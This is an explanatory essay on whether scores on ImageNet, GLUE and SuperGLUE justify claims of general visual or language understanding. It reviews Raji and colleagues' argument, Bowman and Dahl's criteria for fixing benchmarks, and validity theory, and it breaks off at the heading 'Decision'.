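# Benchmark validity: whether scores on ImageNet, GLUE and their successors justify claims of broad understanding

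## What ImageNet and GLUE are, and what was claimed from their scores

A machine learning benchmark is a dataset and a scoring rule that a research community uses to compare models. ImageNet and GLUE are two of the most influential. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs, and from 2010 to 2017 researchers used part of it for a yearly contest in naming the object in a picture. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), released in 2018, is a set of nine tests on short pieces of written English. A harder successor, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019. Scores on all three rose quickly, and researchers and companies came to interpret the rise as progress towards machines that can see or understand language in general. Whether the scores justify that interpretation is a question of validity, a concept psychologists developed for their own tests long before anyone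 applied it to machine learning benchmarks.

### Benchmarks and the Common Task Framework

The parts of a benchmark are easy to see in MNIST, which is older and much smaller. The task is the mapping from inputs to outputs that a model has to perform. In MNIST, the model takes a small grey image of a handwritten digit and returns the digit. Machine learning researchers mostly define a task with a dataset of examples rather than a description. The metric is the rule that turns all of a model's answers into one number. MNIST uses accuracy, the share of images the model gets right. Developers fit the model to one set of images and score it on another, the held-out test set, which they keep out of training because a model could otherwise get full marks by storing the answers. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) reports that current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST,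 which the field regards as essentially solved.

A high MNIST score is good evidence that a model can read digits like those in the test set. Someone who treats the score as evidence of "visual understanding" is making a claim about a construct, an ability or property that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct that people say it measures. Intelligence tests raise the same problem because psychologists infer something about general cognitive ability from answers to sequence-completion puzzles, and that inference needs its own support.

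The practice of comparing systems on common data goes back to what its promoters called the Common Task Framework. Early AI researchers had promised a great deal. In 1966, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. After years in which projects like this fell short, officials at DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded much of the work, had trouble telling whether anyone was making progress.

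Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA were the main figures behind the remedy. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) list its elements: a public training dataset with the right answers attached, a set of competitors who each infer a prediction rule from it, and a referee who scores the rules. They date Jelinek's efforts from the mid-1980s, while Freiesleben and Zezulka put DARPA's adoption of the framework in the late 1980s. The framework let researchers who had been getting new results twice a year evaluate an experiment every hour.

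The framework's promoters deliberately chose narrow tasks at first, such as transcribing speech and translating text. Validating a benchmark for these tasks was fairly simple, because one only had to check that it reflected the practical job somebody wanted the computer to do.

### ImageNet

Before ImageNet, computer vision had a yearly contest called PASCAL VOC, which began in 2005. It covered 20 kinds of object and in 2010 contained 19,737 images. Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton wanted a dataset several orders of magnitude larger. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy, so that a whippet is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. The group planned to collect 500 to 1,000 images for each of most of WordNet's about 80,000 concepts. By August 2014 it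 had collected 14,197,122 images covering 21,841 concepts.

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how the pictures got their labels. For each concept, the team sent the WordNet synonyms to several image search engines. Because these return only several hundred to about a thousand images per query, the team also added words from the parent concept ("whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, then saw batches of candidate pictures with a definition of the concept and marked the ones that contained it. They were therefore checking a label that came from a search query, not choosing one themselves. Several workers voted on each picture, and the number of votes depended on the concept. For example, five people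 might have to agree before a cat counted as Burmese, but far fewer before it counted as a cat.

For the yearly challenge, the organisers cut this collection down to 1,000 categories, none of which contained another. In the first year they chose categories at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they replaced 321 categories, dropping some, such as "New Zealand beach", because they could not be marked with a box in an image. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, to test fine distinctions. From 2012 to 2014, entrants had 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. The organisers collected another 100,000 test images for the contest and kept the labels secret. Entrants submitted their predictions to a server, which scored them.

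The main metric was top-5 error. A model gives up to five labels for each picture, and its answer counts as wrong only if none of them is the official label. The winners' error rates were as follows.

| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |

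The large drop in 2012 came from a team at the University of Toronto. Earlier winners had used hand-designed rules to compute image features, then trained a simple classifier on those features. The Toronto team trained a convolutional neural network with 60 million adjustable parameters. This type of model learns its own visual features by passing small filters over the whole picture. A year later, the vast majority of entrants used such networks. The 2015 result comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which describes a way to train far deeper networks, of up to 152 layers. The team combined several of these networks for its entry. As the Common Task Framework was meant to do, the contest gave competing methods one fixed problem, and a method that many in the field had neglected won so clearly that the field switched to it.

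### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Most language models in 2018 handled only one task each and performed poorly on text unlike their training data. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed the GLUE benchmark to reward models that could apply what they learned on one task to others. It combines nine tasks, mostly drawn from existing datasets. Some had hundreds of thousands of training examples and others very few, so that a model would need knowledge from the large tasks to do well on the small ones.

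| Task | What the model has to decide | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this a grammatical English sentence? | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Do these two sentences from the news mean the same? | Accuracy, F1 |
| QQP | Do these two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | Accuracy, F1 |
| STS-B | How similar are these two sentences, from 1 to 5? | Two correlations with human ratings |
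| MNLI | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | Accuracy |
| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence contain the answer to the question? | Accuracy |
| RTE | Does the first text entail the second? | Accuracy |
| WNLI | Does the sentence still follow with its pronoun replaced by this noun? | Accuracy |

(F1 combines two proportions: how many of a model's "yes" answers are right, and how many of the true cases it finds. Matthews correlation runs from -1 to 1, with 0 for chance.)

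One item from RTE, a task in both GLUE and SuperGLUE, has a text reporting that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer at 44. The model has to judge from the text alone whether it entails the hypothesis "Christopher Reeve had an accident". The correct answer is that it does not, because the text does not mention an accident, although Reeve did have a well-known one.

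To get a single score, Wang and colleagues first averaged the metrics within any task that had two, and then took the plain mean over the nine tasks. With $s_t$ for the score on task $t$, multiplied by 100,

$$\text{GLUE score} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{t=1}^{9} s_t .$$

The best model in the GLUE paper's first experiments scored 70.0. This is an average of results on different tasks, some measured in different ways, and not the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. It includes an accuracy of 90.4 on film reviews, a correlation of 33.6 on grammar, and an accuracy of 58.9 on RTE, where guessing scores about 50. It also includes 65.1 for WNLI, which is the score for always giving the most common answer. No model in the experiments beat that strategy on WNLI, so the paper gives every model that score.

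Progress was quick. BERT, a model from Google that learned from large amounts of unlabelled text before any training on the tasks, reached 80.2. By early July 2019 the best score was 88.4, slightly above the estimate for human annotators. The GLUE team had already built a replacement, which Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, presented as a harder test with the same purpose. It has eight tasks:

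- BoolQ: answer a yes/no question that somebody typed into Google, from a short passage (is Barq's root beer a Pepsi product?).
- CB: decide whether a text commits its speaker to a claim embedded in one of its sentences.
- COPA: pick the likelier cause or effect. If a body cast a shadow over the grass, was the sun rising, or had somebody cut the grass?
- MultiRC: mark each of several candidate answers to a question about a paragraph as true or false.
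- ReCoRD: fill in a name missing from a statement about a news article.
- RTE: as in GLUE.
- WiC: decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, such as "board" in "room and board" and in a sentence about boarding up windows.
- WSC: decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun, the problem from which the GLUE team had made WNLI.

The overall SuperGLUE score is again a plain mean of the task scores. Wang and colleagues said they weighted the tasks equally because they lacked a fair criterion for weighting them differently. The test sets range from about 10,000 items for ReCoRD to 146 for WSC, so an eighth of a model's score depends on 146 questions about pronouns.

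How SuperGLUE's tasks were chosen affects what its score can mean. The SuperGLUE team sent a public call to language researchers and received about 30 proposals. (Raji and colleagues mistakenly attribute this call to GLUE.) The team's first criterion was that a task should test whether a system can understand and reason about English text. The other five concerned difficulty, automatic scoring, existing public training data, simple formats and licences. Many proposals were rejected because of their licensing, their complicated formats, or the fact that models already did too well on them. The team then tried the remaining tasks on people and on a BERT-based model, and dropped those that people could not do without long training and those that were too easy for the model. Selection therefore depended partly on a task's relevance to understanding, but also a good deal on whether its data were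 free to share and whether 2019 models still did only moderately well on it.

### The claims

Li has described ImageNet as an attempt to "map the entire world of objects". Raji and colleagues quote this description, along with the 2009 paper's claim that the dataset offers "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". Both claims are about the data, but they easily lead to one about models, because if the dataset covers the world of objects, a model that makes few mistakes on it can presumably recognise the world of objects. When ResNet's error fell below the roughly 5% of a trained human on the same task, some people called the performance "super-human", according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The challenge's organisers had a much smaller aim, which Russakovsky and colleagues described as estimating the content of photographs "for the purpose of retrieval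 and automatic annotation", that is, finding and tagging pictures.

GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation, so its name already makes a broad claim. The 2018 paper opens by describing the human ability to understand language as general, flexible and robust, and Wang and colleagues designed the benchmark to favour models with "general and robust language understanding". But in the same passage they allowed that simple superficial strategies might solve some of the tasks. A year later Wang and colleagues offered SuperGLUE as a hard-to-game measure of progress toward "general-purpose language understanding technologies for English". That is still a large claim, though "progress toward" and "for English" limit it.

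In January 2021, Microsoft's language model DeBERTa passed the human estimate on SuperGLUE. The company announced, in a sentence that Raji and colleagues quote, that "DeBERTa surpassing human performance on SuperGLUE marks an important milestone toward general AI." This claim extends beyond English and even beyond language, but the SuperGLUE score was the mean of eight scores on English text, most of them for choosing among a few given answers.

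Both families of benchmark are now outdated as measures of progress. The organisers retired the ImageNet classification contest in 2017, when the winning error had reached 2.25%. GLUE's creators judged in 2019 that it could no longer measure progress towards their goal, and models reached the human estimate on SuperGLUE in less than two years. But researchers still interpret scores in the same way. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that one question scientists now use benchmarks to answer is whether large language models, the successors of BERT and DeBERTa, "exhibit general capabilities".

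## The argument of Raji and colleagues against general benchmarks

In 2021 Deborah Raji, Emily Bender, Amandalynne Paullada, Emily Denton and Alex Hanna published a position paper at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, disputing claims that benchmark scores show broad understanding. An earlier version, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World*, had appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2020. Raji and colleagues focus on what they call "general" benchmarks, a few influential datasets that researchers treat as stand-ins for a broad ability. Their main examples are ImageNet and GLUE.

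Raji and colleagues argue that no benchmark can measure "visual understanding" or "language understanding", because a benchmark is "inherently specific, finite and contextual". They argue that a museum cannot hold the whole world for the same reasons. The paper's title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street picture book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. He walks through many rooms, including one for things you see in the sky, one for things on the wall and one for carrots, and then asks where the museum has put everything else. He finds a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

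### The premises and the conclusion

The paper does not number its steps. In order, they are roughly these:

1. A benchmark is a dataset and a metric that people take to represent some task or ability.
2. Every dataset is finite. It is also specific (these items, in this format, from these sources) and contextual (somebody chose and labelled the items at a certain time and for a certain purpose).
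3. "Visual understanding" and "language understanding" are vague. Nobody has defined the full set of cases they cover.
4. A score on a dataset can represent performance on a wider set of cases only if the dataset is a fair selection from that set.
5. If nobody has defined the wider set, nobody can make a fair selection from it or check whether an existing selection is fair.
6. Therefore a score on ImageNet or GLUE cannot represent visual or language understanding in general.

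Raji and colleagues state steps 1 and 2 almost in these words. They rely on step 3 when they call the two abilities "vague tasks". They use the museum story to convey by analogy the link that steps 4 and 5 spell out.

Raji and colleagues write, "We do not deny the utility of such benchmarks." A researcher can still use ImageNet to find out which of two methods is better at naming objects in photographs from the web. Raji and colleagues object to describing the result as progress towards seeing in general. The six steps also do not imply that models cannot understand language, since a model could have the ability even if its score were poor evidence of it.

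Raji and colleagues write that benchmarking done well is "not about winning a contest but more about surveying a landscape". They recommend that developers build benchmarks for concrete tasks with a clear scope and stated context, and describe them as such. For broader questions about a model, they suggest other methods, such as looking for its biases and failures.

### Faults in the tasks, the data and the use of scores

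Much of the paper is about faults in existing benchmarks, including how their tasks are chosen. Raji and colleagues think the choice often depends on convenience, and the GLUE paper supports this. Wang and colleagues reused existing datasets because language researchers had "implicitly agreed" that these were challenging and interesting. They didn't start by listing what understanding a language involves and then look for a test of each item.

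GLUE does not test pragmatics, the part of language that concerns what speakers mean beyond their literal words, as when somebody says "It's cold in here" to get a window closed. It also has little negation, according to Raji and colleagues, and it mixes skill in language with knowledge of the world, as does SuperGLUE. A model that gets COPA's question about the shadow on the grass wrong may have misunderstood the English or may know nothing about shadows, but it gets the same score either way.

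GLUE does cover negation in a separate diagnostic set of 1,100 examples, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Experts wrote the set, which also covers double negation, quantifiers, common sense and other difficulties. In one example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but not the reverse.

The diagnostic set does not count towards the GLUE score. Wang and colleagues reported in the SuperGLUE paper that when the best GLUE score passed the human estimate in 2019, models had reached only 0.42 on the diagnostic set, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. People scored 0.80. On some kinds of sentence the models did no better than chance, or worse. The gap shows that a system could beat the human estimate on "general language understanding" while still handling parts of English logic badly. It does not measure how often models fail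 on ordinary text, because experts picked the examples to be difficult.

Benchmarks still often have names broader than their datasets. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that searches more than 20 benchmark suites for test items relevant to a particular use. They built it because it is hard to tell from a benchmark's title what it contains. A "poetry" benchmark, for instance, may contain no haiku.

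Other faults come from data that has lost its context. All nine GLUE tasks are in English, but the benchmark's name refers only to "language". ImageNet's photographs come from the web, where people tend to post pictures of centred objects at normal angles, and they come disproportionately from a few countries. The labels also depend on somebody's point of view. Responding to the paper in *AI off the Rails*, Meredith Martin (2022), a scholar of poetry at Princeton, points out that people use the word "ballad" both for verses printed on a sheet in the eighteenth century and for a song by the rock band Journey. Whether the two belong in one category depends on who is asking and why. Someone who labels a dataset has to decide, and a user who sees only the label will not know that there was a decision.

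The remaining faults concern what people do with scores. Bender described three stages in an interview for TechTalks' *Why we must rethink AI benchmarks*. First, a benchmark's creators describe it in general terms instead of saying, for example, that it tests how well a system sorts photographs from certain websites into a certain number of classes. Researchers then compete for the top score and report their results in the same general terms. Finally, press offices and journalists write about machines that "understand", and readers take that word in its everyday sense.

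Bender thinks this does harm outside research. People who believe that a machine "understands" are more willing to let it screen job applicants or decide who is likely to commit a crime. Within research, she says, the race for top scores displaces slower work, including work on languages that have no large datasets.

Microsoft's post about DeBERTa fits this description only in part. The company made the broad claim about a milestone toward general AI, but, as TechTalks notes, it also stated that the model had not reached human-level understanding of language.

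Nearly all these faults are repairable. The GLUE team could have added a test of pragmatics and put "English" in the name, and Microsoft could have left out a sentence. The six-step argument is much stronger, because it implies that no repair would make a benchmark a measure of general language understanding. This conclusion depends on the claim that "language understanding" has no defined set of cases, since evidence of gaps in GLUE would not establish it.

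### Tasks given by description and tasks given by dataset

The linguist David Schlangen draws a distinction that makes that claim more exact. In *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020), he describes two ways to specify how a task maps inputs to outputs. An intensional specification describes in words what makes an output correct, and an extensional specification is a dataset of examples. His longer treatment, *Language Tasks and Language Games* (2019), uses translation as an example. The intensional specification states that each input is an expression in one language and each output is its translation into another. The extensional specification is a list of such pairs.

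Researchers who have both the dataset and the task description can check one against the other in two ways. They can verify the dataset by checking that each pair is correct, and validate it by arguing that the pairs as a whole are good examples of the task. Schlangen imagines a dataset for describing images in which every picture shows a giraffe. The dataset passes verification if every description is accurate, but it exemplifies the task of describing giraffes rather than images in general.

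The problem with the giraffes is visible because the task description, "describe an image", also covers other images. Many GLUE tasks allow the same kind of check. QQP's task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, so anyone can ask whether questions from Quora are good examples of questions in general. "Language understanding" has no such description, since nobody has said what the inputs are, what the outputs are or what makes an output correct. Critics therefore cannot say how well GLUE's nine tasks represent it.

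Schlangen also examines how researchers get from a task to an ability. Their reasoning, which papers usually leave unstated, is that doing task $T$ well requires a set of capabilities $C_T$, and that these belong to the larger set $C_L$ that competent speakers use:

$$C_T \subseteq C_L .$$

A model that does well on $T$ must then have acquired part of what speakers have. This reasoning is only as informative as the description of $C_T$. Saying that a task requires the ability to do that task is trivially true, while saying that it requires working out the grammatical structure of a sentence is a claim that could turn out false. Showing that a suite covers language understanding would require knowing what is in $C_L$ and how it divides. Schlangen writes that there is no theory of whether, or how, language competence divides into capabilities that a model could learn separately.

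### Finiteness and the missing set of cases

Step 2 alone would discredit every exam, because all exams are finite, specific and written by somebody. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour on a few local roads, and people accept the result as evidence of how the learner will drive on other roads. Some critics of benchmarks still rely on limited scope alone. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that benchmarks "cannot evaluate the generality of intelligence because of their limited scope". The same reasoning would rule out intelligence tests for people and most school exams.

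Statistics gives an exact account of what finiteness costs. Suppose that the $n$ items in a test set are a random draw from a larger set and that a model gets a proportion $p$ of them right. The standard error of $p$, as an estimate of the model's accuracy on the larger set, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

If the larger set is much bigger than the test set, its exact size has almost no effect on the margin of error. ResNet's error rate of 3.57% on 100,000 ImageNet test pictures has a 95% margin of about 0.12 percentage points either way. A model with 90% accuracy on SuperGLUE's 146 pronoun questions has a margin of about 5 points, which is wide, but a bigger test set would shrink it.

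But the formula works only if the items were drawn from a larger set. For ImageNet, that set is roughly all the pictures that the same search queries and kind of voting would have produced. The margin of 0.12 points applies to those pictures but not to everything people can see, because the test pictures were not drawn from everything people can see, and no list or rule fixes what that includes or in what proportions.

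A bank that wants a machine to read handwritten amounts on cheques can define the set as the cheques its customers will pay in next year, take a sample of this year's, and consider how much the two years are likely to differ. Nobody can do this for language understanding. Someone would have to decide whether text messages should count for more than contracts, how many items should involve irony, and in which languages. Two teams could decide differently, build two careful test sets and rank the same models differently, and no fact would settle which ranking was correct.

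This problem affected both GLUE and SuperGLUE. The SuperGLUE team lacked a fair criterion for weighting its tasks, and such a criterion would have to come from a defined set of cases. In the GLUE paper, Wang and colleagues wrote that natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, has "no natural input distribution". They gave this as one reason why results on the diagnostic set would not reflect a model's overall performance. But four of GLUE's nine scored tasks are also inference tasks, so the same objection applies to the GLUE score.

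Many benchmark makers do not take a proper sample even where they could. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, found that 27.0% of them used convenience sampling, taking whatever items were at hand. Only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling for any of their items. One of the review's examples is AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Because AIME bans calculators, its question setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence about problems with awkward numbers. Benchmark makers could fix this, because "competition problems with numbers of any size" is a set they can define.

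Raji and colleagues also reject the obvious remedy of adding more tasks, because no one has defined the full set of tasks that make up language understanding. A suite of fifty tasks covers more ground than a suite of nine and is harder to dismiss, but nobody can say what share of language understanding it covers. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) applies the point to large language models and argues that narrow benchmarks cannot characterise broader capabilities "even when aggregated". It adds that the mismatch between scores and claims has worsened since 2021, as developers claim generalised intelligence on the basis of very many limited tests.

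Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument, because drawing a fair sample is not the only way to justify a conclusion about a wider set of cases. Psychologists have no complete list of the situations that call for intelligence, and they defend intelligence tests with other evidence. For instance, people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and scores help predict results at school. Researchers could look for the same kind of evidence about benchmarks, so the "cannot" in step 6 is too strong. The argument does establish that a score on a general benchmark is not enough by itself to support a claim about general ability, and that whoever makes the claim has to supply the rest of the evidence.

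### Bowman and Dahl's criteria for repair

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued for repairing benchmarks. Samuel Bowman is one of the creators of GLUE and SuperGLUE, and George Dahl is a researcher at Google. Their paper came out after the workshop version of Raji and colleagues' paper and a few months before the conference version, which quotes it, so it is not a reply to the finished argument. Bowman and Dahl agree that benchmarking in the field "is broken" and note that the systems at the top of the leaderboards can fail simple tests of the skills the leaderboards are meant to measure. They propose four criteria for a good benchmark.

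The first is validity. If one system clearly beats another on the benchmark, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. At a minimum, the items should cover the full range of words and constructions people use in the chosen domain and test all the behaviour the task requires. They should also be free of accidental patterns that would let a system approach human scores without that behaviour. An improvement on such a benchmark should then carry over to any other sound test of the same task in the same domain.

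Bowman and Dahl find no easy way to collect items like this. Naturally occurring text rarely comes as a passage with a question, and factual knowledge can matter more in it than language skill. Experts tend to write about the phenomena they already study, while crowd workers produce many easy and repetitive items. Some researchers had turned to adversarial filtering, which keeps only the items that an existing model gets wrong. A new model can then score higher than the old one just by making different mistakes, because the test no longer includes the items that the old model answered correctly and the new one would fail.

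Bowman and Dahl's second criterion is reliable labels. Most Americans would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but some people have seriously argued that it does. When a dataset contains many such items, a model can learn from the training data which answer most annotators give. It can then score higher than any single annotator, who only reports a personal judgement, and people may mistake this for super-human understanding. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that about 20% of the examples across several entailment datasets were significantly ambiguous.

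The third criterion is statistical power, which depends on the number of items and their difficulty. A few thousand items are typically enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%. A rise from 98% to 98.1% also removes one in twenty of the remaining errors, but detecting it takes far more items. Bowman and Dahl say it takes a hundred times as many, but the usual formula for comparing two independent proportions gives about twelve times as many, because scores near 100% also vary less. On optimistic assumptions, Bowman and Dahl estimate that a dataset of 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million.

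Finally, a benchmark should favour the less socially biased of two otherwise equal models. Because no single list of biases would satisfy everyone, Bowman and Dahl suggest reporting separate bias tests beside the main score. SuperGLUE requires entrants to run a gender bias test, but the two found that most papers with SuperGLUE results leave it out.

Bowman and Dahl agree with Raji and colleagues more than the two papers' conclusions suggest. They admit that there is no general way to prove that a benchmark measures an abstract task, and they limit their goal to understanding "in the context of some specific well-posed task, language variety, and topic domain". This restriction removes much of the difficulty in step 3, because researchers can sample paragraphs from the English Wikipedia but can't sample from "language" as a whole. None of the four criteria would justify generalizing from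 Wikipedia to language as a whole, so on that point Bowman and Dahl effectively accept Raji and colleagues' argument.

Some of the difficulty remains even when the domain is narrowed to a definite set of texts, such as Wikipedia's paragraphs, because there is no definite set of questions to ask about them. Bowman and Dahl want a benchmark to test "the full range of skills" that a reader of those paragraphs needs, but somebody would still have to decide what the skills are and how much each should count.

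The real disagreement between the two sides is over what makes a task worth a benchmark. Suppose a team produced a flawless set of multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. For Bowman and Dahl, whose goal is "primarily scientific", it would measure a real part of language understanding and help researchers decide what to work on next. Raji and colleagues would accept it as a measure of answering such questions, but they would object to calling it a test of understanding and would ask who needs a machine that does this and in what setting. The six steps do not settle that disagreement. They count against claims that go beyond the domain, but they give no reason to think that a benchmark with no practical user is useless to science. That part of the paper is a view about what the field should value, and it needs a separate defence.

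Bowman and Dahl mostly want better data, while Raji and colleagues also want people to change what they claim and reward. Better data would not stop a company from calling a good score a milestone toward general AI.

### Responses

Martin wrote her response after hearing Bender present the paper at a workshop in March 2022. She agrees with its argument and extends it to training data. She argues that the enormous amount of text and pictures on the internet does not make it a "sample" of human culture, because nobody organised it as one. She also proposes a hard test for machine learning research: a result should help answer a question that somebody outside the field cares about. She worries most that linguists, literary scholars, social scientists and computer scientists have no common language in which to make these objections together.

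Later writers have mostly taken the argument as a starting point. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticism of AI evaluation, calls it "a central reference point". The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) repeats part of the argument, noting that benchmarks presented as measures of "general" performance often hide cultural biases and disagreements among annotators.

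*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition at all, and slightly less than half came with no justification or evidence that they measured it. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that the lack of such evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". This is a stronger claim than Raji and colleagues make, and stronger than the figures support. If a benchmark has no definition, nobody has shown what it measures, but it may still reliably show which of two models is better at its items.

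Bender also co-wrote the paper that popularised the name "stochastic parrots" for language models, which implies that they only recombine patterns from their training text. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) accepts the criticism of benchmarks but argues against that description of the models. It presents tasks in invented languages as evidence that models form abstractions based on meaning. The tasks were nevertheless difficult for models that had done well on established tests. One of these models had scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, and 87.5% on WinoGrande, a test of pronouns and common sense.

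The paper considers whether the invented languages simply call on different abilities, but rejects this explanation because much of what people call reasoning requires grasping abstractions based on meaning. It finds it more plausible that at least some of the established benchmarks lack construct validity. That explanation assumes that the tasks in invented languages are a valid test of reasoning, which needs the same kind of evidence as the claims made for HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

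## The inferences between a score and a claim about ability

Validity theory is a way of working out what evidence a claim about general ability needs besides a benchmark score.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validity as a property of an interpretation or use of test scores rather than a fixed property of the test. A GLUE score may be good evidence that one model is better than another at nine English tasks but poor evidence that either understands English. The idea is as old as the term "construct validity". Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, held that researchers validate the inferences people draw from a test, so the same test can support some inferences and not others.

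Freiesleben and Zezulka apply Kane's approach to machine learning. They write the general form of an inference from a benchmark as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I ,$$

where $M(F)$ stands for the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $A$ for some additional assumptions and $I$ for the conclusion. If the scores are correct and the assumptions hold, the conclusion follows. If nobody has supported the assumptions, a correct score is not enough.

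To check a claim, a researcher states the conclusion exactly, lists the assumptions it needs, collects evidence for and against each one, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The researcher then repeats these steps for the narrower conclusion. Kane compares the inferences in such an argument to the spans of a bridge, because one failed span makes the bridge useless.

Suppose a clinic is considering a language model that scores 90 on GLUE. Someone infers from the score that the model understands English, and from this that the clinic can use it to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's scheme, these two inferences involve four steps: generalisation, extrapolation, conceptualisation and decision.

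### Generalisation

The clinic first has to know that the score was not an accident of the particular test items. The measured quantity is the empirical error, the average error of a model $f$ on the evaluation dataset $D_e$:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its correct label and $\ell$ scores the difference between the label and the model's answer. For GLUE's film reviews, $\ell$ can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A model that misclassifies 100 of 2,000 sentences then has an empirical error of 0.05.

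The quantity of interest is the expected error, which is the average over everything the items could have been:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell(f(X),\,Y)\big].$$

$X$ and $Y$ are an input and label drawn at random from the distribution that produced the test items. Nobody can observe this error directly, but the empirical error is a good estimate of it under three conditions:

- The evaluation data are independent of the model. For example, its developers did not train it on the test items.
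- The items are independent draws from a single distribution.
- There are enough of them.

These conditions are sufficient, but Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that weaker ones are sometimes enough. When researchers look at their test scores before designing the next model, that model depends on the test data. They may still be able to estimate its expected error, but they need a larger test set or have to accept a wider margin. A random sample from a fixed population can also replace independent draws from a distribution.

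For the clinic's model, the conditions have to hold for each of GLUE's nine tasks. The formula fits only the tasks that GLUE scores by accuracy. F1 and the correlations depend on the whole set of answers and are not averages of errors on single items, so their margins need a separate calculation. If the conditions hold and the margins are right, the clinic knows that the model would again score about 90 on new items collected in the same way from the same sources. Those sources include film reviews and questions from Quora, but no messages from patients.

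### Extrapolation

Extrapolation extends a claim from one benchmark to others. Freiesleben and Zezulka require that performance be similar on related problems and on data from other sources, and that scores on one metric be informative about scores on other relevant metrics. The second condition is looser because changing the metric nearly always changes the scores. It may be enough for the models to keep the same ranking.

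The claim determines which other benchmarks are relevant. A claim about English reviews needs tests on reviews of restaurants and books as well as films. A claim that a model understands English needs tests on far more kinds of text, including emails, conversations, legal documents and text messages full of spelling mistakes.

Extrapolating from a model's average score is riskier than extrapolating from its scores on single tasks. A model that scores 95 on eight GLUE tasks and 50 on RTE, where guessing also scores about 50, has a GLUE score of 90. Somebody who saw only the average might expect the model to do fairly well on other tests of whether one text entails another.

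Freiesleben and Zezulka find that ImageNet rankings of models carry over to other image datasets much better than the scores do, and they limit their conclusion to rankings. A ranking may be enough for a researcher choosing between two methods, but the clinic needs more, because even the best of ten models may miss too many urgent messages.

### Conceptualisation

Conceptualisation extends the claim from benchmarks to a task described in words, a description Schlangen calls an intensional specification. The benchmark's problem has to capture what is essential to the task, its data have to represent the relevant kinds of case, and its metric has to reflect success. More scores are of limited help because these conditions mostly call for argument about what the task is.

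Freiesleben and Zezulka show how a metric can fail, using an example from ImageNet, where a model may give five labels for each picture. A photograph of a dog sitting in a street is labelled "miniature schnauzer". The answer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counts as correct. The answer "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" counts as an error, although it is much more sensible.

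A researcher could make this kind of argument for a single GLUE task such as QQP, but not for "understanding English", which has no task description. Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Kane in treating abilities like this as theoretical properties, and they add two conditions for claims about them. A plausible theory must explain what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities, and the test data must include the observable behaviour that the theory connects with the ability.

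The two standard faults of psychological tests are hard to notice without a theory of the ability being tested. One is construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out part of the ability, as GLUE leaves out pragmatics. The other is construct irrelevance, where something other than the ability affects the score, such as knowledge of the world in a test of language. Irrelevant factors are difficult to detect because they can raise scores as well as lower them.

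The clinic's argument is weakest here, because no theory of understanding English lies behind GLUE.

### Decision

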